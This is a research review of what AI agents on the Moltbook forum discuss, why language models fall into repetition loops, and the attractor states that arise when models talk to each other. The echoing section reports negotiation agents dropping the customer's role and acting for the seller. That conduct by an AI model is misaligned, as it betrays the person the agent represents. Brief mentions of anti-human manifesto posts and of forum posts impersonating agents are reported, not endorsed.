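Ayan concludes that a few narrow themes do not dominate the agents' posts once token transactions are removed, and that the range of topics is comparable to that of a small human platform. Of the 815,779 remaining posts, 29% were about AI, agents and their tools, 11% about cryptocurrency and finance, 9% about Moltbook itself, and 7% about consciousness, identity and memory. Another 36% fell into what Ayan calls a long tail, which includes creative writing, food, religion and sport.

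The same figures can also be read as showing a narrower discussion. The topics of agents and their tools, Moltbook, and consciousness and memory all relate closely to an agent's situation on Moltbook, and together they account for 45% of the discussion. How narrow the discussion in the table looks depends on which topics count as agents writing about themselves.

| Study | Posts counted | What counts as talk about agents | Share |
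|---|---|---|---|
| Ayan | 815,735 discussion posts | Consciousness, identity and memory | 7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 44,376 posts of all kinds | Identity, memory, consciousness or existence | 11% |
| Dube and colleagues | 272,620 substantive English posts | Agents' own identity, abilities or experiences | 21% |
| Ayan | 815,735 discussion posts | Consciousness, identity and memory, plus agents' tools and Moltbook itself | 45% |

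Filtering out token transactions has an even larger effect. If they count as one topic, with 62.8% of all posts, the Herfindahl index is at least 0.628², or 0.39, whatever the other posts are about, so Moltbook has at most about 2.5 effective topics. Without the transactions, Ayan's 300 topics range from 574 to 5,296 posts each, which gives at least 170 effective topics.

Dube and colleagues' collection must have missed most of the minting, since Ayan counted more posts on 9 February alone than they gathered in 23 days. When they classified the emotional tone of all English texts, fear was the most common label after neutral, at 43% of non-neutral texts. After they removed formulaic material, fear fell to 25%, behind joy at 34%. The fear label is also a poor guide to what the texts express. In a check of about 210 substantive posts labelled as fear, the largest group, 20%, expressed existential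 anxiety, and only 6% concerned a concrete technical risk.

The period studied matters because the mix of participants changed quickly. Many accounts joined in the first five days, which explains the greetings. Li compared posts from before and after the site's outage in early February and found that social posts fell by 60%, technical posts rose by a third, and topic entropy fell from 1.81 to 1.73 nats. That is a small narrowing, from 6.1 to 5.7 effective categories out of eight, and differences in which accounts returned could explain all of it. Ayan's two months of data include the launch and a calmer March, but the topic analysis pools them, so it cannot show whether conversation narrowed. A pooled count can look broad even if posts covered only a few subjects on any given day.

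The studies also use different topic methods. Jiang and colleagues defined nine categories, so they could find at most nine, while Ayan set the number of topics at 300. Ayan's "long tail" contains the topics whose keywords matched none of the named themes. "Other" would be a more accurate name, since a long tail usually means many tiny topics and all 300 are of broadly similar size.

These findings do not show whether agents discuss a narrower range of topics than people on a similar site. Ayan did not run the topic model on a human forum, and Dube and colleagues acknowledge that they made no matched comparison with people either. People on a new platform for programmers might also talk mostly about programming and the platform.

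There is less evidence on individual agents, and it does not suggest that most are fixated. Of 18,300 agents with at least five discussion posts, Ayan classed 46% as generalists, which posted in several submolts, and 34% as specialists, which kept to one or two. But many specialists posted only in "general", a submolt where agents can write about anything. Shekkizhar and Earle found that 67.5% of agents with ten or more comments varied their wording a lot, and that only 3.6% wrote mostly from a template. They measured this by compression, which is unreliable for short texts, so the 67.5% may be too high. An agent can also vary its wording while keeping to one subject.

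### How much of it did people prompt?

If a person told an agent to found a religion, the resulting post says little about what agents discuss when left alone. Li tried to separate prompted from autonomous posting by its timing. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a timer, so its posts should come at regular intervals, while a person may send an instruction at any moment. For each account, Li computed the coefficient of variation of the gaps between posts:

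CV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

A CV below 0.5 counts as regular and suggests an autonomous agent, and one above 1 counts as irregular and suggests human prompting. Li collected 91,792 posts by 22,020 accounts up to 5 February. About 65% of the accounts had fewer than the three posts needed for a score. Of the other 7,807, 26.5% were regular, 36.8% were irregular and 36.7% were in between. Dube and colleagues cite Li as finding signs of human influence in 54.8% of agents, but that figure does not appear in Li's text of 7 February.

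Li did not know which operators prompted their accounts and which left them alone, so Li could not check the method directly and looked for other signs of human involvement. Among the most irregular accounts, 28.5% had an owner on X with no followers, compared with 18.3% among the most regular. Posts by irregular accounts also scored higher for promotion and other supposed signs of prompting. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and the timing categories explain only about 3% of the variation in the content score.

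Irregular timing can also arise without a person. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts on a random fraction p of its visits, the gaps between its posts have a CV of √(1 − p). The CV is 0.71 if it posts on half of its visits and 0.95 if it posts on a tenth, so Li's method would put it in the middle group in both cases, even though nobody prompted it. It would count as regular only if it posted on more than three quarters of its visits. A script that posts in bursts can have a CV above 1, as can an agent whose owner's computer is sometimes switched off. Conversely, an agent that a person prompts on a schedule looks autonomous.

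The outage causes a more serious problem, because Li's description of the calculation includes no step that removes it. Moltbook went offline after researchers found that its database was open to anyone. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. If an agent posted exactly every four hours except during the outage, ten four-hour gaps and one 68-hour gap would give it a CV of about 1.9, so it would count as irregular. With a 44-hour gap, the CV would still be 1.5.

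This also weakens what Li treats as the best confirmation of the method. The site had reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li infers that accounts under human control came back first. But any account that had also posted before the outage has the long gap in its record, and that gap alone could make it count as irregular. Scoring the days before and after the outage separately would show how much of the difference remains.

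Li then traced six stories that made headlines, each to the earliest post containing certain keywords. The accounts that started the consciousness story, the cryptocurrency promotion and *Crustafarianism*, a mock religion about crustaceans and moulting, were all irregular. The account behind the first anti-human manifesto fell in the middle group. The other two stories, about a secret language and about agents saying "my human", began with accounts that had posted too little to classify. None of the six stories began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that the viral stories were overwhelmingly driven by people.

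The timing evidence for this conclusion is weak because it concerns only four accounts. If four accounts were drawn at random from those Li could classify, there would be about a 14% chance that at least three were irregular and about a 29% chance that none were regular. Li also reports that anti-human content fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.14% after it, and attributes this to operators having to set up their prompting again. But use of "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 7.0%, and Li attributes that decline to a disruption of Moltbook's own suggestions, which had invited agents to share something they had helped their human with. A drop after the outage is therefore not enough to show that humans had prompted the content.

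There are better reasons to doubt the headlines. Li cites the security firm Wiz's finding that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 per owner. If many of an owner's agents share a persona, one person's choice of subject may look like a crowd converging on it. 404 Media found that the open database let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. A screenshot from those weeks is therefore poor evidence of what any agent did by itself.

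It seems plausible that a person wrote the religion's founding post, which announced that 63 "Prophet seats" remained. It reads like a joke or a marketing campaign, though a model could have written it. It is less clear whether a person started the talk of consciousness. The keywords included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li found 9,955 posts and comments with such words, 85% of them top-level posts. Even if a person prompted the first, that wouldn't explain the thousands that followed, which could come from other owners' prompts, personas, copying or what the models tend to write anyway.

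Li's grouping of posts by meaning also suggests that prompting is not the whole explanation. Irregular accounts were concentrated in promotion and spam, while regular accounts spread more evenly over technical, philosophical and social subjects. The largest coherent group, with 9,091 posts, contained philosophical and technical material from accounts of every timing type. If the timing classes are roughly right, excluding the prompted accounts would remove much of the promotion and spam and leave much of the philosophical material. But an agent's owner may have written its subject into the persona weeks earlier, so regular timing does not show that the agent chose it.

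### After March 2026

None of these content studies extends past 29 March, less than three weeks after Meta's purchase, so they do not show what agents were discussing by autumn 2026. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* covered 18 weeks but did not count topics. By March, agents were making roughly as many discussion posts as token transactions each day, so a later sample would contain far less minting than one from February even if agents' interests had not changed. Dube and colleagues predict that the self-reference and shallow threads will last as long as OpenClaw assembles agents' contexts in the same way, but they have not yet tested this over a longer period.

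## Why does a language model repeat what is already in its context?

A language model can get stuck repeating itself even with no other agent in the conversation, because a phrase already in its context usually becomes more likely to appear again. Researchers studied this in short generated texts years before agents began posting on forums.

### The most probable text is repetitive

The simplest way to choose each token is *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable one. *Beam search* follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps those with the highest overall probability. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared such methods on GPT-2 Large (762 million weights) by having the model continue the openings of web pages. The paper counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times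 in a row. This happened in 73.7% of continuations with greedy decoding and 28.9% with beam search, compared with 0.3% of human texts. Picking tokens at random according to the model's probabilities lowered the rate to 0.2%, but the text was often incoherent.

Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase became more probable each time it recurred. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones.

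Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in more detail. They trained a model of similar size on Wikipedia articles, gave it contexts in which one sentence occurred up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, and further copies raised it again until it levelled off. The probability rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with than for strings of random words. This helps explain why greedy decoding, which writes probable sentences, gets stuck so often.

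Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut, which is to predict that words seen earlier will be followed by whatever followed them then. This is often a good guess. The model can't have learned to repeat sentences from seeing many repeated ones, because only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text repeat the one before.

### A loop in numbers

Suppose Juniper, the invented forum agent, may write the sentence "The patient light waits" several times in a row. Let pₙ be the probability that the next sentence is the same one again after n appearances in a row:

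pₙ = 0.95 − 0.90 × 0.6ⁿ

The numbers are made up, but the curve has the shape that Xu and colleagues found. It rises steeply and then levels off, here at 0.95.

| Appearances so far (n) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of another (pₙ) | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

If the software always picks the most probable sentence, Juniper can't leave the loop once a sentence has appeared twice. Repeating it is then more probable than all the alternatives combined, and each repeat raises that probability further.

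With random choice, Juniper can always stop repeating a sentence, but stopping becomes less likely as the repetitions accumulate. A sentence that has appeared once has a 16% chance of reaching five appearances in a row (0.41 × 0.63 × 0.76 × 0.83). One that has reached five has a 65% chance of reaching ten. Once the probability of repeating reaches its ceiling of 0.95, Juniper will on average write the sentence 19 more times before it stops (0.95 / 0.05). With a ceiling of 0.99, the average would be 99.

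Lowering the temperature can make repetition much more likely. Software divides the model's score for each option by the temperature t before converting the scores to probabilities, so halving t squares the odds between any two options. If Juniper can only repeat its sentence or say one other, halving t raises the odds of repeating from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1, and the average run grows from 19 repeats to 361. Holtzman and colleagues also found more repetition at a lower temperature. When the software chose among the 40 most probable tokens, 0.8% of continuations ended in repetition at a temperature of 1, and 8.9% did at 0.7.

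A language model generates text one token at a time, so for a ten-token sentence to recur with probability 0.95, each token needs a probability of about 0.995. Random sampling can depart from the repeated sentence at any token, which is one reason it prevents most verbatim loops.

### Induction heads

Part of the explanation for this copying may lie in *attention heads*. These are components of a language model that, at each position in the text, give weights to the earlier positions and bring information forward from those with the highest weights. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Take this sequence, where the model has to predict the eighth token:

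the · patient · light · waits · while · the · patient · ?

1. In an early layer of the model, another head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of "light" now carries the information "comes after *patient*".

2. At the second "patient", the induction head compares the current token with these records. The position of "light" matches, so it gets most of the head's attention.

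3. The head copies "light" forward, which raises the probability that "light" comes next.

4. If the software picks "light", the same steps now promote "waits", and then "while". The model can reproduce the whole phrase in this way, one token at a time. The context then contains two copies that support a third.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads as attention heads that continue "A B … A" with "B". They do this regardless of what A and B mean, which would explain why even random strings of words became more probable in the experiments on repeated sentences.

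Researchers find induction heads by feeding a model random tokens that repeat and measuring how much attention each head gives to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) did this for Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads. About 3% of them scored at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the highest scored 0.98. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) also found induction heads in OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion weights.

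Developers can't just remove induction heads, because a model needs to copy to spell an unusual name the same way twice or to follow a pattern from examples. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), which traces the concept to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2021, notes that disabling the heads removed most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its context. Finding induction heads in a model does not prove that they cause a particular loop, since other components contribute and some heads lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

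### Repeating a call that has just failed

An agent's context also contains reports on whether its actions worked. When an agent makes a *tool call*, it writes a line of text that software runs as a command. If the call fails, most agent software adds the call and the error message to the context and runs the model again. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether these reports discourage the agent from repeating mistakes, as they should.

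Gumaan built a simulated office with twelve tools and prepared calls with typical mistakes, such as a missing argument or a misspelt tool name. Six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, received identical test cases. Gumaan then measured how much the record of a failure changed the probability of the same call:

G = log p(call | context before) − log p(call | context with the call and its error)

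A positive G means the record discourages repetition. G was negative for all six models and averaged −17.4 nats, or about −1 nat per token, so the record made each token of the failed call almost three times as probable on average. The failed call's average share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 when the choice was between it, the correct call and two other wrong ones. The effect per token was similar when three of the models repaired short programs.

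Greedy decoding would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. All six models were more likely to repeat the call after it failed, but the exact repeats would have come mostly from the three SmolLM2 models, at rates of 27% to 43%. The rate was 3% for one Qwen model and zero for the other two models.

To separate copying from misunderstanding, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the software had recorded the call. 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the call's text being present. Rewording the error made almost no difference. A second failure of the same call added 3.3 nats and a third added only 0.7, so the effect levelled off, as it does with repeated sentences.

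An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not lower their probability (the change was +0.07 nats, with a confidence interval that included zero). Gumaan then ran one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 tasks with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task.

| After a failure, the agent's software | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
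| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Keeps both, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Keeps both, but blocks the exact text of failed calls | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Deletes the failed step | 33% | 80% | 67% |

With only 24 tasks, the instruction's effect on repetition is too uncertain to count as a reduction. The instruction increased the number of solved tasks, but the experiment doesn't show why. Blocking the text clearly reduced repetition but didn't increase the number of solved tasks. In one run, the agent kept its faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so every attempt was technically new.

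Deleting the failed step did worst because it restores the context that led to the mistake, and greedy decoding then makes the same choice again. This qualifies the main result, since agents in these runs repeated themselves much less with the failure on record than without it. In the earlier test, Gumaan had chosen mistakes that the models would not have made on their own, so copying from the context could only make them more likely. In these runs, the agent's own mistake was already its most probable action, and recording it at least changes the context. The standard method of keeping the failed call in the context may therefore be better than deleting it, but worse than describing the failure without quoting the call.

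### Sampling, penalties and training

The most common remedy is to choose tokens with some randomness while excluding very improbable ones. *Top-k sampling* chooses from a fixed number of the most probable tokens. *Nucleus sampling*, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, chooses from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set value, such as 0.95. With that value, only 0.4% of continuations ended in repetition, close to the human rate, and the text stayed more coherent than with unrestricted random choice. But *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) points out that the underlying model still assigns too much probability to repetition.

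A *repetition penalty* lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, including those the text needs again. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 4 E4B, a small model from Google, for a long program in the language Rust. With a strong penalty of 1.30, at least 20 of 30 attempts contained corrupted code. The model wrote a made-up command, "writable!", because the penalty had lowered the score of the correct "writeln!", which it had already used. It also wrote "I cannot help with thus" instead of "this". A penalty of 1.15 caused no such errors, and the larger 31B model worked even at 1.30.

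Developers can also train a model against repetition. *Unlikelihood training* adds a second term to the usual training loss:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over tokens c that have already appeared, so the loss grows when the model gives these tokens a high probability. The coefficient α sets the strength of this penalty. Training with the penalty reduced repetition in tests by Xu and colleagues, but when they fed the trained model repeated sentences, each copy still made the next more probable.

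The DITTO method trains a model on artificially repeated sentences, teaching it to halve a token's probability with each copy. This reversed the tendency for repetition to make further repetition more likely. With greedy decoding, the share of duplicate sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, but 22% of four-word sequences were still duplicates, compared with 1.1% in human text.

### Changing one neuron

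Lazaridis and colleagues tried to remove repetition loops by editing a model's weights directly. The four Gemma 4 models they worked with often got stuck when asked for long lists. When asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, looped in seven of eight attempts. In one attempt, it listed most of the first 47 correctly and then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry. This happened with nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.7, so randomness did not prevent the loop.

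A *neuron* in a language model is a number that the model computes in one layer and that influences later layers through a set of output weights. The researchers recorded a loop, estimated how much each neuron contributed to the repeated token, and tested changes to the neurons with the highest estimates. In E2B, reversing the sign of one neuron's output weights reduced loops from 13 in 128 attempts to none.

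But they had chosen the neuron using these same prompts. On 96 attempts with new random seeds and new prompts, mostly rewordings of the old ones, loops fell only from 6 to 4. Five loops disappeared and three new ones appeared, which is compatible with the edit having no effect. The model also reached a natural end less often, in 81 attempts instead of 90.

Larger edits did better in some models. Switching off three neurons in E4B reduced loops from 18 to 2 in 96 new attempts, and switching off 1,062 in the 31B model reduced them from 13 to 3. In the 26B model, the chosen edit did no better than random edits of the same size. The ranking of neurons also changed from one recorded loop to the next, even for the same prompt, so a neuron that stops one loop may not stop another.

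Stopping a loop does not ensure that the model finishes its answer. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer outputs on three difficult lists, the edit to the 31B model reduced word-for-word loops from 24 to 10 in 48 attempts. But the model kept correcting itself until it reached the length limit in 26 attempts, up from 6, and ended its answer naturally in 10, down from 16. In one example it wrote "I am looping" and then went on doubting the same episode title. The researchers suspect that the model could not recall the title, and an edit against repetition cannot supply it.

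A similar gap appeared after Qwen3.5-4B was trained to prefer other tokens at the point where a loop begins. One detector flagged the output as repetitive for 181 of 400 test prompts before training and for none afterwards. Yet on 113 of those 181 prompts, the trained model's output still ran to the length limit.

### Why a repeated subject can survive

All these remedies act on tokens or on loops that a program can detect, but a subject can continue in many different words. Suppose the next noun in Juniper's post is "lighthouse" with probability 0.5, "beacon" with 0.2, "lamp" with 0.2 and "recipe" with 0.1. If the software bans "lighthouse" and rescales the rest, "beacon" and "lamp" each get 0.4 and "recipe" gets 0.2. The chance of staying on the subject falls only from 90% to 80%. A penalty on all three lighthouse words would still leave related words such as "keeper", "harbour" and "storm"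 unpenalised. The earlier text about lighthouses also remains in the context, and a model learns from ordinary writing that a text usually stays on its subject.

The agent that padded its faulty call and the model that kept rephrasing its doubts are small examples of this displacement. The conversations Kong and colleagues studied fit the same pattern, since they narrowed even as their vocabulary grew. A penalty on earlier words also has no effect on a subject that returns in a new session through an agent's memory store.

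The experiments on repeated sentences show that repeating the exact wording makes further repetition more likely. They did not test whether the same is true of a subject when the wording changes. It probably is to some extent, because coherent writing requires staying on a subject, but separate measurements are needed to determine how strong the effect is and whether it has a limit.

### Larger and newer models

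The early experiments used models with fewer than a billion weights and no training in following instructions, but much more capable models still produce verbatim loops. Gemma 4 31B looped in 13 of 64 attempts when it wrote out its reasoning first and in one of 64 when it did not. The prompts for these attempts included known triggers. None of the four Gemma models looped in 128 attempts to list the US states or the chemical elements, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use.

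The evidence on failed tool calls comes from models with at most 1.7 billion weights. Within each model family that Gumaan tested at more than one size, the larger models copied less. A line fitted to all six models would reach zero copying at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out one model at a time gives estimates from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the figure. Neither study tested the largest commercial models, so it is unknown how strongly a failed call or a repeated sentence affects them.

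Most of what agents write on Moltbook also doesn't resemble verbatim loops, since few active commenters relied mostly on a template. Copying within a context could still contribute to stock phrases, but it can't by itself explain why agents with varied wording would return to the same subjects.

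## What happens when two models talk with no outside input?

When two models talk only to each other, a phrase or subject that one introduces is likely to reappear in a reply. Researchers have run such conversations between two copies of one model, between two different models, and between agents negotiating a deal.

### Two copies of Claude

The best-known result comes from a *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. For its May 2025 card on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other at length and wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit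 words, rows of emoji or nearly empty messages. Anthropic named this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it emerged without intentional training.

Retellings often merge two stages of these conversations, talk of consciousness and spiritual themes. The forum comment *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* puts the share of conversations that reach spiritual bliss at about 100%. In its system card, Anthropic gives 90–100% for talk of consciousness, but only "most" for spiritual themes.

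Anthropic also counted words in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. The emoji averages are less reliable. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine tenths of the total.

The first stage is not very surprising, because two AI models that may discuss anything, and know they are talking to an AI, have an obvious subject in common. The later stages are harder to explain this way, and they also appeared in automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role. It entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. In one of these tests, it began by planning a criminal network and ended with short lines about emptiness in the style of Zen Buddhism.

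When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spiritual stage. The option to leave may simply have cut the conversation short, so this does not show that it changed the conversation's direction.

Later Claude models have drifted towards other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. The most common main topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (35%). For Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50%), and for Opus 4.6 it was "performativity" (46%), roughly the question of whether the model's words are a performance. The Opus 4 figure is far below the original 90–100%,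 probably because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations with itself ended in circular talk about being unable to finish.

### Other models, other endpoints

Models from other companies also fall into recurring patterns. Two copies of GPT-5.2, told only to be a helpful assistant and openly invited to talk, tend to design frameworks and procedures and then revise them over and over. Two copies of Grok drift into dense strings of invented terms. When the opening message named climbing as the subject, the GPT-5.2 pair discussed it sensibly at first, then worked on how to explain climbing grades to a stranger, and ended by sending each other the same two lines, "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale".

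Rules against frameworks, code and numbered versions delayed GPT-5.2's habit of producing them, but by turn 22 the pair had built a branching set of choices. In three runs with the same rules and climbing as the subject, the models stayed on climbing and analysed it in minute technical detail. These informal runs were few and not systematically scored, so they show that endpoints differ between models but not how often each one occurs. They also suggest that a model can keep its usual style when the subject changes.

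All these models were trained as assistants. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* instead tested two *base models*, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2, which have learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. The models took turns for 25 rounds, starting from 50 different sentences taken from novels, news, scientific papers and other sources. Each model saw only the other's latest message. The researchers judged that 35 of the 50 conversations fell into repetition. One began with a sentence about train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and then became a series of sentences like "I like to go to the local grocery store", each naming a different place, such as the pharmacy, post office or library.

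Each pair repeated whatever phrase it happened to reach, and the researchers report no common theme across conversations like the one seen with Claude. Repetition therefore does not require an assistant's personality, though that personality may help explain why many conversations arrive at the same theme. The study had no runs in which a model answered itself, so it cannot show whether the second model made repetition more likely.

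### Which models pull their partners?

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) compared seven models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. One debater supported a statement and the other opposed it. The debaters were copies of the same model in *self-play* and different models in *mixed play*. Ko and Geiping computed an embedding for each response and subtracted the average embedding for its topic. This removes most of the topic information, so their results mainly concern how models write and argue.

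In self-play, the debates began close together in this space and then moved apart, with each model heading for its own region. The same thing happened when both debaters had a neutral role, and repeated runs of selected debates returned to similar regions. Ko and Geiping also calculated a separation score. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, and they treat values above 1 as evidence that the regions are separate. But the squared distance already includes both spreads:

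average squared distance = spread of A + spread of B + squared distance between their centres

The score can never fall below 1. Two models with equal spreads and the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models in the table scored lower. The repeated runs and the neutral debates are better evidence than this score that endpoints are specific to each model.

In self-play debates on assigned topics, a judge model rated how much each response commented on the conversation itself, from 0 to 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 and Qwen 3.5 averaged 0.12. This agrees with Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation in open-ended exchanges.

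In mixed play, the two models' endpoints were on average 23.6% closer together than in self-play. The distance shrank by 68% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart. To find out which model had moved, Ko and Geiping placed each endpoint on a line where 0 is the model's own self-play endpoint and 1 is its partner's. Claude Haiku moved least, to 0.27 on average. In every pairing, Haiku moved its partner further than the partner moved Haiku, though the difference was tiny with Qwen 3.5. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation.

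GPT-4.1 nano moved most, to 0.67, but the published pairings include it only once, with GPT-4o mini, so it may move less with other partners. Chance could also explain part of the movement. If a model's self-play endpoint is unusually far from the partner's region, an ordinary second run will look like a move towards the partner. Scoring a second self-play run in the same way would show how large this effect is. Chance alone would not bring the two models' endpoints closer together, so the models probably still influence each other to some extent.

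### Agents that take over their partner's role

An agent can imitate its partner so closely that it drops its assigned role and writes or decides as if it had its partner's role, which is called echoing. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had customer agents negotiate with seller agents over cars, hotel rooms and supply contracts. Each side had private goals, and the sellers could look up their stock, so the conversations had some outside input. In one negotiation, the customer's agent began to write like a hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

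The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer agent with three sellers, for a total of 66 configurations and more than 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o judged the transcripts and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150. Echoing rates varied with the model and the setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations in every kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 in 2–10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply contracts. Greater capability does not seem to explain GPT-5's low rate, since the two small Llama 3.1 models also had rates of about 10%.

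Models that wrote out their reasoning first echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that did not, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Explicit instructions to represent only the customer's interests reduced echoing in some models but did not eliminate it. Echoing was much rarer in conversations between a doctor and a patient.

On average, echoing began at turn 7.6, which is late in conversations that mostly ended before turn ten. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that the original instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. Their most effective remedy is consistent with this. Each agent had to begin every reply by stating its role in a separate field that its partner did not see. This reminded the agent of its role, and echoing fell to 9%. They tested this only with GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because Gemini could not combine the required format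 with tools. The 9% is therefore not comparable with the averages of 33–38%, which include the Gemini model that echoed most.

Echoing affects an agent's role rather than the subject it discusses, so it is not topic fixation. But it shows that a partner's text can outweigh an agent's standing prompt within ten turns, even when the agent has a clear task.

### Passing a text down a chain

In a conversation, the context grows with every turn. A *transmission chain* avoids this because, as in the children's game of telephone, each model receives one text, writes a new one and passes only that to a fresh copy. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it). They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, but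 not their topics.

For each model, instruction and property, they fitted a straight line:

value at the end of the chain = I + s × value at the start

If s is between −1 and 1, feeding the result into further chains leads to a fixed value, I / (1 − s), called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. With I = 0.3 and s = 0.4, the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.6. Every combination tested had such an attractor. It was strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase", so more open-ended instructions led to stronger attraction.

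Greater "strength" here means that the starting text has less effect on the result, not that the results are extreme or similar to one another. If the final texts had random lengths unrelated to the starting texts, for example, the slope s would be zero and the strength would be 1, its maximum. Fitting a straight line can also mislead when texts end up in two groups, as they did for positivity with two Llama models, because the calculated attractor may lie between the groups. Toxicity is a clearer case because it quickly settled in a narrow range near zero.

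Perez and colleagues also found changes that a test of single outputs would miss. The difficulty of a text barely changed after one step but changed dramatically over a whole chain. On one task, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic texts than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama3-8B's texts were much less toxic. Evidently, a tendency too small to notice in one reply can become visible when outputs are fed back as inputs.

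### How a slight bias could grow

Scott Alexander applies this idea to Claude in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, published on Astral Codex Ten. When people asked ChatGPT to copy a photograph repeatedly, each copy differed slightly from the last, and after hundreds of copies the people had become caricatures and everything else had disappeared. He suggests that Claude likewise has a slight tendency to bring up consciousness and spirituality, which is too weak to show in an answer about flatworm genetics but could build up when two copies of Claude keep responding to each other.

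A simple equation makes the argument precise. Let x(t) be the strength of a theme in message t:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b

Here, a is the share of the theme that a reply carries over from the previous message, and b is the amount the model adds by itself. The theme stops changing when x(t+1) equals x(t), which happens at b / (1 − a) for a between 0 and 1. Both rows of the table start from a conversation without the theme and use b = 0.1.

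| Messages so far (t) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| a = 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

The first message is the same in both rows, so a test of single replies would find no difference. But the theme ends up five times as strong when replies carry over 90% of it as when they carry over half. Its final strength does not depend on its starting strength. With a = 0.9, for example, a conversation that begins at 2.0 falls towards 1.0. But if a is 1 or more and b is positive, the theme grows without limit.

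Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, was surprised that one theme dominated so completely. Based on the equation, one possible explanation is that Claude is no more inclined to introduce spirituality than several other themes, but its replies preserve more of it. The dominant theme in a long conversation would then be the one that replies preserve best, even if the model raises others more often.

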